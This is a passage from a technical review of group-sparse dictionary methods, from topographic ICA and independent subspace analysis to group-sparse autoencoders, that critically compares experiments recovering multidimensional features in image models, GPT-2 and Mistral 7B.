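Topographic ICA has no boundaries between groups. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, arrange the components on a line or grid and let each one depend on those nearby. They build this order into training instead of sorting the components afterwards because photographs seem to contain more possible components than ICA can return at once, and the arbitrary subset it returns may leave out some of the filters that belong together.

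A neighbourhood function N(i, j) specifies which components are neighbours. If the components are arranged on a line, for example, N(i, j) can be 1 when i and j are at most m places apart and 0 otherwise. With m = 1, each neighbourhood contains a component and its immediate neighbour on each side. The researchers choose this function in advance, and Hyvärinen and colleagues left the problem of learning it from data for future work.

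The model extends the earlier explanation of energy correlation, in which two filter outputs share a factor d. Now each component has its own factor, built from hidden sources of activity r₁ to rₙ, none of them negative:

sᵢ = dᵢ·uᵢ, where dᵢ = φ( Σₖ N(i, k)·rₖ )

The uᵢ are independent with mean zero, and φ is a fixed monotonic function. Neighbouring components share some sources, so they tend to be strongly active together, although their signs are unrelated. Components whose neighbourhoods don't overlap are independent. If each component's neighbourhood contains only itself, the model reduces to ordinary ICA.

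The exact likelihood contains an integral with no closed form, so Hyvärinen and colleagues maximise a lower bound instead. For whitened patches zₜ and perpendicular filters vᵢ, it is

Σₜ Σⱼ h( Σᵢ N(i, j)·(vᵢᵀzₜ)² )

The inner sum is the energy of the neighbourhood centred on j. If h is the negative square root, as it essentially was in the main image experiments, training minimises the sum of the neighbourhood norms.

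To compare this with separate groups, consider eight components on a ring with m = 1, where only two components are active, with strengths 3 and 4.

| Distance between the two | Sum of neighbourhood norms |
|---|---|
| 1 place | 17 |
| 2 places | 19 |
| 3 or 4 places | 21 |

With separate groups, the sum would be 5 if the two components shared a group and 7 if they didn't, however close together they were. With overlapping neighbourhoods, the sum increases gradually as the components move apart, which suits continuous features such as a drifting edge.

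Independent subspace analysis is the special case in which N(i, j) is 1 when i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise. All the components in a group then have the same neighbourhood, so the group's norm appears in the sum once for each component. This only multiplies the sum by a constant if the groups are equal in size, but otherwise it penalizes larger groups more heavily.

### Maps learned from photographs

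Hyvärinen and colleagues trained the model on 50,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, reduced to 160 dimensions. They arranged the components on a grid whose opposite edges join, so that none lay at a border. The filters looked like those of ordinary ICA, but neighbours on the grid had similar positions, orientations or stripe widths. Their phases were very different, as in the groups that independent subspace analysis found.

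The map depended on the neighbourhood the researchers chose. With squares of 3 × 3 components, stripe width was an important factor in the arrangement. With 5 × 5 squares, orientation and position mattered far more, and the filters became longer. A cross of five components was too small and gave results closer to those of ordinary ICA. So although the map reflects a real dependence between filters, the data alone do not determine which of their properties organise it.

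In a larger run, with patches of 32 × 32 pixels and a grid of 25 × 25 components, the neighbourhoods behaved like complex cells. As the phase of a pattern changed, a neighbourhood's weakest response was usually at least half its strongest, which was not true of single filters. The neighbourhoods were about as selective for orientation as single filters. Ordering the components made them only slightly less independent. An approximate measure of redundancy was about 2% higher than with ordinary ICA, whereas replacing ICA with principal components raised it by 50%.

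Under the model, the energy correlation between two components should fall to zero as they get further apart on the grid, but it levelled off above zero. Hyvärinen and colleagues expected much larger patches to fix this. A contrast factor shared by the whole patch would also keep the correlation above zero, and a topographic map cannot represent a dependence that links every component to every other.

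Neighbours on a map can also be unrelated. When the researchers applied topographic ICA to magnetic recordings of brain activity, it placed signals from biting side by side, and did the same with two signals from eye movements. But it also placed a heartbeat next to the signal from a digital watch lying a metre from the sensors. That pairing was a coincidence and did not recur consistently in other runs. Every component on a grid has neighbours, even one that is independent of all the others, so a feature with only one dimension would get neighbours too.

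Later image models relaxed some of these assumptions. *Correlated topographic analysis* (Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues, 2013) allows neighbouring components to have correlated values as well as correlated energies. A two-layer model from 2010, listed in Hyvärinen's *Publications*, learns the weights of both layers, so the data can determine which filters the model pools.

### Can an autoencoder learn its groups?

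Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann considered four ways to let an autoencoder form its own groups.

- **Reassignment.** Every so often, regroup the latents according to their Jaccard similarity, which is high when they fire on the same inputs. Engels thought this simplest option was worth trying, but they never did.
- **Consecutive runs.** Put the latents in a fixed order and treat any unbroken run of active ones as a group. If latents 4, 5, 6 and 9 fire, the groups are {4, 5, 6} and {9}, so groups can differ in size from one input to the next. Engels believes that Brinkmann, who had the idea, tried it without promising results, but he gives no details.
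- **Decaying affinity.** Let the link between two active latents weaken with the distance between their positions. Engels does not say whether anyone tried this version, which comes close to topographic ICA on a line.
- **Group space.** Give each group a learned position in a space of one or two dimensions, and treat nearby positions as related.

Learning the latents' positions requires a force that pushes them apart, or all the latents could collapse into one group. Topographic ICA avoids this because its positions are fixed and only the filters change. Calculating the repulsion for every latent would take a lot of compute, and the repulsion may make it hard for two points on a line to pass each other.

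Engels tested the group space on a small table of learned positions, without an autoencoder. The training data listed which items had occurred together, and the loss pulled those items to within a distance of 0.1 while pushing the rest at least 1 apart. The method found the pairs both when only one pair occurred at a time and when each pair occurred independently with probability 0.1, but in the second case chance co-occurrences pulled the whole set of points into a circular shape. The second case is more realistic because features in a language model often occur together. A ring in the group space would therefore not be evidence of a ring in the activations.

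These trials are too limited to rule out learned groups. Only the consecutive runs seem to have reached an autoencoder at all.

*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an autoencoder that derives a graph of relations between its features, uses the graph as an extra training signal, and then derives it again from the updated dictionary. This loop resembles the reassignment that Engels and his colleagues never tried, although the graph links individual features.

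Other methods impose a spatial arrangement on something besides an autoencoder's latents. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) ties together the codes of neighbouring patches in an image. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) arrange a language model's units on a two-dimensional sheet and train the model itself with a loss that favours smooth activity across the sheet. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a topographic sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations.

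### Why a wrong grouping persists

Even with fixed groups, training can in principle change which latents are grouped together, because it can turn any latent towards any direction. Engels tested this by training an autoencoder on artificial data, shuffling the learned vectors among the groups and resuming training. The autoencoder could not rearrange them into the correct groups. He explains that the loss is lower when related latents share a group, but it does not push them towards the same group when they are in different ones.

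A small calculation shows how training can get stuck. The data contain two rings of radius 1 in perpendicular planes, with only one ring present at a time, and the autoencoder has two groups of two latents whose strengths can be negative. If each ring has its own group, the sum of group norms is 1 at every point. If each group instead holds one axis from each ring, the sum averages 4/π ≈ 1.27.

To correct the mistake, the groups have to exchange a latent. The most direct way is to turn one decoder direction gradually into the other while keeping the two perpendicular. The reconstruction stays perfect throughout, but the average penalty rises to about 1.32 before it falls to 1. Small downhill steps would therefore undo the start of the exchange and return to the wrong grouping, though other routes may avoid this rise.

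Topographic ICA can get stuck in a similar way. Hyvärinen and colleagues generated artificial data from 20 components arranged on a ring. When the method used the same neighbourhoods as the data, it recovered the components' order from several random starts. With smaller neighbourhoods, it found the right order only in local patches. Neighbourhoods somewhat larger than those in the data improved the result, which surprised the researchers. Wide neighbourhoods might also help an autoencoder escape a bad start, though ordering tens of thousands of latents would be much harder than ordering 20 components.

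### How many dimensions does a group use?

Groups of different sizes are also possible without moving any latents. Training can start with groups that are larger than most features need and discourage each group from using all its dimensions. SASA does this with a penalty on the map that turns an activation into the group's contribution:

λ·Σ ‖D_g·E_g‖_*

D_g holds the group's decoder directions, and E_g holds the corresponding part of the encoder. The double bars with a star denote the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the map's singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly the map transmits one of its main directions. A group that transmits two directions at full strength and ignores the rest has a nuclear norm of 2, and one that transmits six has a nuclear norm of 6.

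Suppose that an activation has mean squared size v along one of the group's directions, and that the group transmits a fraction s of it. If no other group interferes, this direction contributes

v(1 − s)² + λs

to the loss, which is smallest at s = 1 − λ/(2v), or at s = 0 if v is below λ/2. The group therefore drops directions in which the feature hardly varies.

Because v is an average over all inputs, a feature present on 1% of them adds only 1% of its active size to v. The penalty on its group does not depend on how often the group fires. A value of λ that removes the spare dimensions of a common feature could therefore also remove real dimensions from a rare one.

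Dalili and Mahdavi tested the penalty on activations that combined eight of 128 features, which had from 1 to 8 dimensions. Each group had ten latents. They measured a group's effective rank as the number of singular values needed to account for 90% of the sum of the squared singular values.

| Penalty | Effective rank for 1-dimensional features | Effective rank for 8-dimensional features | Variance explained |
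|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 7.1 | 8.1 | 98.3% |
| On | 4.2 | 7.9 | 97.2% |

The penalty reduced the number of dimensions used by the right groups, but a one-dimensional feature still occupied about four. Without the penalty, a one-dimensional feature occupied almost as many dimensions as an eight-dimensional feature. The extra dimensions may arise because an active group's spare latents can reconstruct noise or parts of other features without activating another group. Even with the penalty, the size of a group's subspace is therefore a poor guide to the dimension of its feature.

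Fel and colleagues also measured the stable rank of each group's codes in DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, allowing groups of up to 16 dimensions. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. If a code varies equally in two directions and not at all in others, its stable rank is 2. The average across groups levelled off near 3 as the allowed group size increased. They contrast this with independent subspace analysis, in which researchers set the group size by hand, although the groups of four in the image experiments are close to this average.

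Stable rank can be well below the number of dimensions a feature needs. Suppose weekdays have the six-dimensional representation described earlier, and its waves with one, two and three cycles a week account for 60%, 25% and 15% of the variance. The largest share along any single direction is 30%, so the stable rank is 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. The result for DINOv3 shows that a few directions dominate the typical group, but the remaining dimensions may still carry part of the feature's shape. An average also hides differences between groups. Fel and colleagues suggest that the value of three may come from the spatial nature of visual tasks, so language models could well differ.

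The subspaces of different groups can overlap. For each pair among the 500 most active groups of a SASA trained on GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi measured the highest cosine similarity between any direction in one group's subspace and any direction in the other's. The median was 0.13, and only 0.16% of pairs exceeded 0.5. Randomly placed five-dimensional subspaces would have a similar median, so most of these groups overlap little. This doesn't show that GPT-2's features are equally separate, since limiting an autoencoder to a few active groups discourages redundant ones.

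### Groups that are not subspaces

Group sparsity requires only a rule about which latents may be active together, and that rule need not describe a multidimensional feature. Fel and colleagues note that older work on structured sparsity also used trees and overlapping sets.

In *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, Li and Ren use groups to separate broad features from specific ones. They want to prevent absorption, in which a latent for words starting with S fails to fire on "short" because the latent for "short" encodes that information instead. Their autoencoder has five groups, and the sparsity penalty halves from each group to the next, so the last group's penalty is a sixteenth of the first's. A group here is a level in a hierarchy and can contain many unrelated features.

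Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, group values from two different inputs. They study models such as CLIP, which represents images and captions in a shared space. Ordinary autoencoders trained on such a space often learn latents that respond only to images or only to text. To discourage this, Kaushik and colleagues encode an image and its caption separately, as z and w, and add the penalty

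Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

The penalty is the usual sum of group norms, but each group consists of a single latent's values on the image and the caption, so it favours latents that fire on both. Each latent still has only one decoder direction, so this kind of group can't represent a multidimensional feature such as the ring of weekdays.

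## Do group-sparse autoencoders recover whole features?

A group-sparse autoencoder recovers a feature whole if one group fires whenever the feature is present and that group's coordinates give the feature's value. Checking this requires knowing something about the feature beforehand. Researchers who build artificial data know everything about its features, and those who study image networks can at least control what is in the picture. For language models, researchers know little in advance beyond the calendar rings and a few families of related words.

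### Planted manifolds

Fel and colleagues planted 128 features in a space of 128 dimensions. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres and other curved shapes spanning two or three dimensions. Every data point was the sum of four features, without noise. After training the autoencoders, they matched each feature to the group whose activity best predicted its presence, and measured how much of the feature's variance that group alone could reconstruct.

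| Method | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Least squares with the true subspaces | 0.99 |
| The three block-sparse designs | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| SMixAE | 0.71 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 |

The block-sparse designs come close to the ceiling, so in this setting they do recover whole features. The TopK score is harder to interpret. A single latent can't reconstruct a sphere, so Fel and colleagues allowed the SAE as many latents per feature as the feature has dimensions, and picked the best-fitting ones. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a blog post about the same work, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe this selection as an advantage for the SAE. But the limit on the number of latents could also be a handicap. An SAE without negative strengths can represent a ring perfectly with four latents, one at each end of two axes, but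 any two of them reconstruct only half of the ring's variance. A line segment centred on zero needs two such latents, but the limit is one. An SAE of this kind that represented every feature perfectly would therefore score about 0.5.

Fel and colleagues describe their baseline as the Vanilla design with one latent per group, which allows negative strengths, so it should have had little trouble with the line segments. If it had recovered those perfectly, an average of 0.53 would leave only about 0.06 for the curved shapes. The low score may well be due partly to the scoring or the baseline's settings, and not only to splitting.

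Dalili and Mahdavi didn't limit the number of latents when they measured how well each method reconstructed their own planted features, which had up to 16 dimensions. Here both methods had 64 active latents, which for SASA meant four groups of 16.

| Dimensions of the feature | Variance explained by TopK | Variance explained by SASA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| 8 | 96.6% | 98.4% |
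| 12 | 94.6% | 97.8% |
| 16 | 92.6% | 95.6% |

The SAE lost little information, and it was slightly better than SASA on one-dimensional features. SASA improved how features were organised. It used 1.0 groups per feature for features with up to 12 dimensions and 1.2 for those with 16, while the SAE used about two latents per dimension.

Both datasets favour methods whose assumptions match the data. Every activation is a sum of points from a few flat subspaces, which is the structure a group-sparse autoencoder is built to represent, and all the features are equally common and equally strong. These tests can show that training works when the assumptions hold, but not whether they hold in a real network.

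This affected the mixture of factor analysers most, because it models each activation with one region and the data were sums of four features. Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces it had learned, but for each activation they chose the few that fit best and solved for all their coordinates together, in some runs with a short round of further training. This raised the score from 0.38 to 0.88, so the mixture had learned fairly good subspaces, but its own decoder couldn't add their contributions together. They present the change as a heuristic because it abandons the mixture's probabilistic model.

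They also modified SMixAE, whose designer had already noted that it failed on this kind of data. They removed the rectifier, so that codes could be negative, and selected groups separately for each activation instead of across a batch. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.85. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Duplicate groups for one circle

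Group-sparse autoencoders can fail to recover whole features even from synthetic data that fit their assumptions. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* describes a test with 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions. To make each circle, Engels drew two random unit vectors a and b and used the points a·cos θ + b·sin θ. The circles are slightly elliptical because random vectors in 200 dimensions are only nearly perpendicular. Each circle had a 1% chance of appearing in a data point, so each point contained 16 circles on average.

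The experiment began with ordinary SAEs of 12,800 and 25,600 latents. Their decoder directions lay almost exactly in the planes of the circles, although the SAEs recovered only about half of the variance. The larger SAE had about twice as many directions in each plane, a clear case of feature splitting. Engels said that a circle needs at least four non-negative latents, but three are enough.

The group version put latents in groups of two and penalized the sum of the group norms. Both latents in a group ended up in the plane of the same circle, as intended, but they had the same direction. Copying lowers the penalty because one latent of strength 1 has a norm of 1, while two identical latents of strength 0.5 give the same reconstruction with a norm of 0.71. An additional penalty on positive dot products within a group stopped the copying and made the two directions perpendicular. The other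 problem, that several groups represented the same circle, was never really solved.

Part of that second problem may have been unavoidable. If the latents couldn't be negative, as the count of four implies, a group of two perpendicular latents reaches only a quarter of its plane, so one group can't cover the whole circle. Two groups can, if one holds the directions right and up and the other left and down, but both must be active on half of the circle. The sum of norms averages 1.27 on that half, compared with 1 where a single group is enough. Four groups, one for each quarter, would bring the sum down to 1 everywhere, so the penalty is lower with four groups per circle than with two. If the latents could be negative, one group would reach the same minimum.

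The data were also far more crowded than those of Fel and colleagues. The 1,600 planes have a total of 3,200 dimensions in a 200-dimensional space, whereas Fel and colleagues' 128 manifolds have a total of about 240 in a 128-dimensional space. An average data point used 32 dimensions, compared with about seven in theirs. It is hard to say how much of the difference in results comes from crowding and how much from the ban on negative strengths, because the experiments also differ in their penalties and group sizes.

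### Curves in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an older network that classifies photographs, has neurons that respond to curves. Cammarata and colleagues described them in 2020. Each neuron prefers curves at one orientation, and together they cover the full circle of orientations except for some gaps. Gorton later trained an SAE on the same network and found latents for most of the missing orientations.

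Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian autoencoder with groups of 16 latents on this network, and one of its groups responded to curves at every orientation. To find out how the group used so many dimensions, they showed the network synthetic curves rotated through 360 degrees. They then split the group's contribution into waves by how many cycles each completes in a full turn. The first wave places the orientations on an ordinary circle. The second repeats every 180 degrees, and the third every 120 degrees.

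| Cycles per turn | Network's response | Group's contribution | Control with noise | Bell-shaped detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.6% | 58.9% | 65.6% | 43% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 18.3% | 0.04% | 30% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 12.0% | 0.04% | 16% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 0.04% | 7% |

Any closed curve can be written as a sum of waves, so Fel and colleagues ran a control to check whether the higher waves were just noise. They fed the same group an artificial response that contained only the first wave, plus random noise as strong as everything else in the real response. The higher waves then accounted for almost none of the variance, so those in the real response must come from the network.

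They also suggest that some neurons, which earlier researchers had seen respond to two opposite orientations, read from the second wave. This may be right, but a row of separate detectors would also produce these waves. The last column gives the shares for idealised detectors spaced evenly around the circle, each with a bell-shaped response with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. These shares are close to those in the network's own response. The waves and the detectors may therefore be two descriptions of the same activations, just as Gurnee and colleagues accept both a curve and local features as descriptions of how a model represents character counts.

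The group holds all the orientations together, so a researcher doesn't need to find and assemble the pieces. But the first wave makes up a larger share of the group's contribution than of the network's response, so the group smooths the curve somewhat.

### Sunlight, shadows and pretzels

DINOv3 had no known feature to check against, so Fel and colleagues made one. They rendered twelve three-dimensional models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving an artificial sun around and above them. They ranked the groups of a trained autoencoder by how closely their contributions followed the lighting. One group tracked the amount of sunlight reaching the object and another tracked the amount of cast shadow, and both were active on all twelve models. The norm of the first group followed the true brightness as the sun circled at each height.

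This is good evidence that the group represents lighting and not some particular object, but weaker evidence that lighting needed a group. The brightness matched the group's norm, a single number that an ordinary latent could in principle supply. Fel and colleagues say that an SAE would split lighting among many latents, but they predict this from their theory, and the rendering experiment did not show it.

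Their comparison on photographs did include an SAE. For each of 1,000 kinds of object, they looked for the single group or latent that best detected it. Groups did better at every level of sparsity, and larger groups did better still. However, the researchers used labelled images to choose the best direction inside each group, which gave groups an extra chance to fit the task that latents, with only one direction each, didn't have. In a second comparison, which didn't use labels, maps of where groups of four fired in an image were about five times smoother than the maps for single latents, as one would expect if groups follow extended things such as surfaces and lighting.

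The remaining experiment changed the output of Stable Diffusion XL, a network that generates images from text. One group in an autoencoder trained on it responded to pretzels. Fel and colleagues prompted the model for a picture of a pretzel and held the group at a chosen position for four steps of generation. Different positions gave pretzels with different twists and braids. In similar experiments with hats, men and cups of coffee, they arranged the positions on a grid, and neighbouring positions produced similar pictures.

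So the position inside a group affects what the model draws. Because the prompt already asked for a pretzel, the experiment tests control over the variety of pretzel, not whether one appears. It also doesn't compare this method with steering by a few ordinary latents. The axes of the grid had no clear meaning, which Fel and colleagues consider natural for a concept that isn't a combination of separate one-dimensional ones.

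### Counting the bits

A larger or less constrained autoencoder will usually reconstruct activations better, so reconstruction alone is a poor way to choose between groups and single latents. Fel and colleagues therefore compared description lengths, meaning the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once, and its length is spread over all the activations. The message for each activation then contains the active groups, their coordinates, and whatever the reconstruction missed, up to some tolerated error.

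Groups save the most bits in the first part of the message, which identifies the active latents. Choosing k out of G groups takes log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of possible choices. Naming 10 of 1,000 groups therefore takes about 78 bits. If each group has three latents, 30 of 3,000 latents are active, and naming them one by one would take about 239 bits. The coordinates need the same number of bits in either case. A coordinate with variance σ² takes about ½·log₂(σ²/δ) bits when the tolerated squared error is δ, so a coordinate whose variance is 16 times δ takes 2 bits, and 30 of them take 60.

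The saving of 161 bits is real only if latents tend to fire in fixed sets of three. An SAE can activate any 30 latents, so if each feature had one dimension, it could describe an activation with fewer latents than a group-sparse autoencoder could.

To set the tolerated error, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely until simple classifiers trained on them began to fail. Performance at recognising and outlining objects hardly dropped until the rounded activations retained only 80% of the variance, but estimating depth required about 90%. Fel and colleagues then trained 288 autoencoders of different sizes. At the 80% level, the Grassmannian design gave the shortest descriptions with groups of two to four latents, regardless of how many groups there were or how many were active.

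The case for groups is weaker than this suggests, because of how the baseline was built. In the Grassmannian design, the encoder is the decoder run in reverse, and the version with one latent per group has the same restriction. Most SAEs learn the encoder and decoder separately, as the Vanilla design does. With that design, the best group size was between one and three, so in some settings the ordinary SAE was as good as any. Each curve in the comparison also keeps the number of groups fixed, so groups of three have three times as many decoder directions as the SAE on the same curve. The description length penalizes the extra directions, but comparing the best SAE with the best group code, each at any size, would be more convincing. Fel and colleagues trust the general direction of the result more than any particular group size, because the minima were shallow.

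### Pairs of latents in GPT-2

Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann trained group SAEs on the activations of GPT-2 at layer 7, where Engels and colleagues had earlier found the calendar rings by clustering. At the same sparsity, the group SAE explained slightly more variance than a ReLU SAE and preserved GPT-2's predictions slightly better, though much better SAEs than the ReLU kind were already available. In many groups, the two latents fired on nearly the same inputs and had related meanings. The latents within the dictionary were less similar to one another than usual, which might indicate less splitting, but many of them were duplicates, so Engels considers this weak evidence.

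When the researchers plotted the planes of individual groups, some were fairly interpretable, but none showed striking multidimensional structure. Engels thinks clustering an ordinary SAE might have found the same examples.

They also tested the autoencoder on the circle of months. They collected sentences ending in the name of a month, took the 25 latents that responded most, and reconstructed the activations from those alone. A circle appeared in the third and fourth principal components with both the group SAE and the ordinary SAE. In the ordinary SAE, most latents fired on one month and pointed straight at it. In the group SAE, many fired on several neighbouring months, perhaps because they were learning the plane as a whole.

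About half of the 25 latents in the group SAE shared a group with another of the 25. This is far more than expected by chance, so the pairs captured something about the calendar. But the 25 latents still came from roughly 19 different groups, so the ring was spread over many pairs when it should have fitted in one.

The team briefly tried two other ways of selecting groups. The TopK version worked especially badly, and neither version reproduced the gain in explained variance. After about three months they lost interest. Engels calls the results negative because the method didn't accomplish anything useful, not because it failed a particular test. A reader who had tried to recover hierarchies of features with group sparsity replied that it was a struggle even on toy data.

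Looking back, Engels doubted whether a dictionary of groups is the right tool. A model's token embeddings are the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer. An SAE with one latent per token would reconstruct them perfectly with one latent active at a time. Yet there are probably more multidimensional structures among the embeddings than there are tokens, since the same words can belong to many rings and curves. He also saw no good way to measure success, because only a few multidimensional features are known, and a group of related latents may just be a set of correlated one-dimensional features.

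### SASA on the same layer

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on the same layer of GPT-2 and got better results, though they measured success differently. Their main model had 4,096 groups of six latents and activated 20 groups per token. They compared it with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders trained on the same 300 million tokens, with the same number of decoder directions (24,576) and the same average number of active latents (120).

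| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| First-letter absorption (lower is better) | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Family absorption (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Family member identified correctly | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The baselines were well matched to SASA, with two exceptions. Only SASA's training raised the learning rate gradually at the start and rescaled the inputs to a standard size. It is unclear whether these differences helped SASA.

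The first row shows how much grouping worsens GPT-2's predictions. Dalili and Mahdavi replaced GPT-2's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted the next token, on a scale where 100% means no damage and 0% means the damage from setting the activations to zero. SASA fell 1.3 points short of 100%, about four times the best SAE's shortfall of 0.3 points. Some extra loss is unsurprising, because SASA has to select its 120 latents in blocks of six.

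The next two rows measure absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one. The first-letter measure uses individual latents for every method. The family measure covers ten families of words, such as weekdays, colours and countries, and compares single SAE latents with whole SASA groups. A group can cover a family with six directions while a latent has only one, so the test gives SASA more capacity per unit counted.

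Results for other sizes suggest that this matters. Dalili and Mahdavi trained all four methods at three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. SASA had the best average family absorption in all nine settings, but the best average first-letter absorption, where the units were equal, in only four. On a stricter first-letter measure, which counts only cases where all the main latents are inactive, it was best in eight. Groups do seem to make such cases rarer, but they don't reliably reduce absorption in general.

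The fourth row comes closest to measuring whether a feature is whole. Dalili and Mahdavi chose one SASA group, or up to six SAE latents, that detected a family such as weekdays. They then used a simple classifier to predict from the values of that group or those latents which weekday was in the text. SASA's score of 86.2% shows that its groups often encode both that a weekday is present and which one it is.

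The comparison is not entirely fair to SAEs, because a latent or group qualified only if it fired on at least half of the family's examples. If the days of the week are equally common, a latent for Tuesday fires on only about a seventh of the examples. An SAE with a perfect latent for each day would therefore have no qualifying latents, even though together they would identify the day without error. One sign that this happened is that, in a smaller and sparser setting, the TopK autoencoder scored 51.6% with up to six latents and exactly the same with up to 24, as expected if no more latents qualified. The test shows that SASA represents the family and the member together, but it doesn't show that the SAE fails to represent the member.

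### Groups that hold more than one feature

SASA did worst on the last row of the table. For this test, a language model described what each latent or group responds to, then used the description to predict where that latent or group would fire. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group with several related values is harder to sum up in one description.

A group can contain a whole feature without isolating it from others. Group 1473 in GPT-2, for example, responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six-dimensional space. A group in Mistral 7B responds to cities, countries and continents, and another in GPT-2 responds to sports, championships and awards. These groups look more like families of features than single features. A token can't name both a weekday and a month, so if the two occupied perpendicular subspaces within group 1473, the group would be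 a mixture under the definition of Engels and colleagues.

The group also provides a ring of months for GPT-2, but it is weak evidence. Dalili and Mahdavi averaged the group's code for each month, then fitted the linear projection that brought the twelve averages as close as possible to evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. With six coordinates and an intercept, a projection fitted to twelve random codes would explain about 55% of the variation in the targets.

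### The months in Mistral 7B

The ring in Mistral 7B is more convincing because the averages for the months formed a complete ring in calendar order inside one group of eight latents, without any fitting to the calendar. In the published SAE for the same layer, the top 12 of the 77 month latents accounted for 28% of the activity, whereas two of SASA's eight groups for months accounted for 67%.

Comparing 77 latents with eight groups exaggerates the difference, since each group contains eight latents, for a total of 64. SASA is still more concentrated, with 67% of the activity in the 16 latents of its two dominant groups, compared with 28% in 12 latents. However, the months still take up more than one group.

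The other comparisons for Mistral were not matched. SASA reconstructed activations slightly better than the published SAE, even though it had half as many decoder directions and half as much training text. It also averaged 80 active latents, compared with 285 for the SAE. Absorption was 25.9% for SASA and 66.1% for the SAE, but some of this gap may come from the SAE's larger number of active latents. In the GPT-2 experiments, all three kinds of ordinary SAE had more average first-letter absorption with 240 active latents than with 60, at every dictionary size.

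Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether Mistral uses what the groups represent. They gave it prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", which it normally completes with a weekday. Removing the weekday group's subspace from the activation at "Monday" cut the total probability of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%. The same test for months cut the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect, and removing another group's subspace had little effect.

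They then replaced "Monday" with an unrelated noun and added the group's average contribution for weekday names. Adding it at twice its normal size raised the probability of a weekday from 5.0% to 80.1%. The method worked even where a weekday made little sense. Adding the month vector to prompts written for weekdays gave month names a probability of 56.8%.

These interventions show that the group affects whether Mistral produces a weekday, but they don't test whether it affects which one, because the added vector was an average over all seven. The group also doesn't seem to contain all of the model's information about the day, since removing it left weekday names with nearly half of the probability. A stronger test of whether the group is a whole feature would move the position within it from Monday to Friday and check whether the answer changes accordingly, as Engels and colleagues did with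 planes they had found by other means.

### Why the GPT-2 results differ

The two studies of GPT-2 used the same layer and reached opposite conclusions, but they disagree less about the facts. Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann looked for new rings and other striking shapes and found none. Dalili and Mahdavi show that groups gather related words, but their only ring in GPT-2 comes from a projection fitted to the calendar. By Engels's standard, SASA's results on GPT-2 might also have been disappointing.

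Group size probably explains some of the remaining difference. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced SASA's groups from six latents to two, family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the 46.4% of the best ordinary SAE. Two latents can't span the representation of the seven weekdays if it has more than two dimensions. But larger groups aren't better on every measure. In a smaller and sparser model, pairs had about half as much first-letter absorption as groups of six, perhaps because more groups can be active at once when each group is smaller.

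Allowing negative strengths may matter as much. SASA allows them, but the group SAEs in *Negative Results on Group SAEs* apparently did not, so no single pair could have represented the ring of months. Fel, Kowal and Byun say that removing the ReLU mattered for all the group methods they tried, though they tested this on planted data and image models.

Fel and colleagues suspect that sums of independent blocks are the wrong model for language, just as single directions are the wrong model for manifolds, and that features that are hierarchical or develop over time need a different kind of unit. SASA's broad groups for time and place fit this suspicion, since weekdays and months look like branches of a larger category. But the favourable results, on images and on language, come from teams testing their own designs, and the unfavourable ones come from a team that tried few variants. Training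 SASA on GPT-2 with pairs of non-negative latents, then changing the group size and the sign restriction one at a time, would show which of these explanations is right.

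## Which assumptions of independent subspace analysis fail for network activations?

Independent subspace analysis penalises the same sum of group norms as a group-sparse autoencoder, but it assumes much more about the data. It assumes that the groups fit into the space without overlapping and occur independently of one another, and its usual density also assumes that values are centred on zero and spread evenly in every direction. Photographs violate some of these assumptions too, since a shared contrast factor makes the groups in a patch dependent. The method still found sensible groups in photographs, so an assumption can be false of activations without doing much harm.

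### More features than dimensions

In independent subspace analysis, the dimensions of the groups can't add up to more than the dimension of the data. Bhalla and colleagues define superposition for manifolds as the case where the dimensions of the features' subspaces do add up to more than the dimension of the activation.

Whitening makes the groups' subspaces perpendicular, as intended, only if the mixing matrix A is square, since AAᵀ = I then implies AᵀA = I. If A has more columns than rows, AᵀA can't equal I.

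Three independent rings in four dimensions can lie in planes that whitening does not make perpendicular. Suppose each ring contributes f·cos θ to the first two coordinates of the activation and f·sin θ to the last two, where f is a point on the ring (two numbers) and θ is 0°, 60° or 120° for the three rings. If the rings are equally common, the data are already white apart from their overall scale, but unit vectors from two different planes can have a dot product of 0.5. Four dimensions have room for only two mutually perpendicular planes, so no rotation can give each of the three rings its own.

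Sparsity can make up for this. Let μ be the largest dot product between unit vectors from different subspaces, and suppose that two codes with at most s active groups each produce the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves at most 2s contributions that add up to zero. If u₁ is the longest of them, then

‖u₁‖² = −Σ u₁·u_g ≤ (2s − 1)·μ·‖u₁‖²

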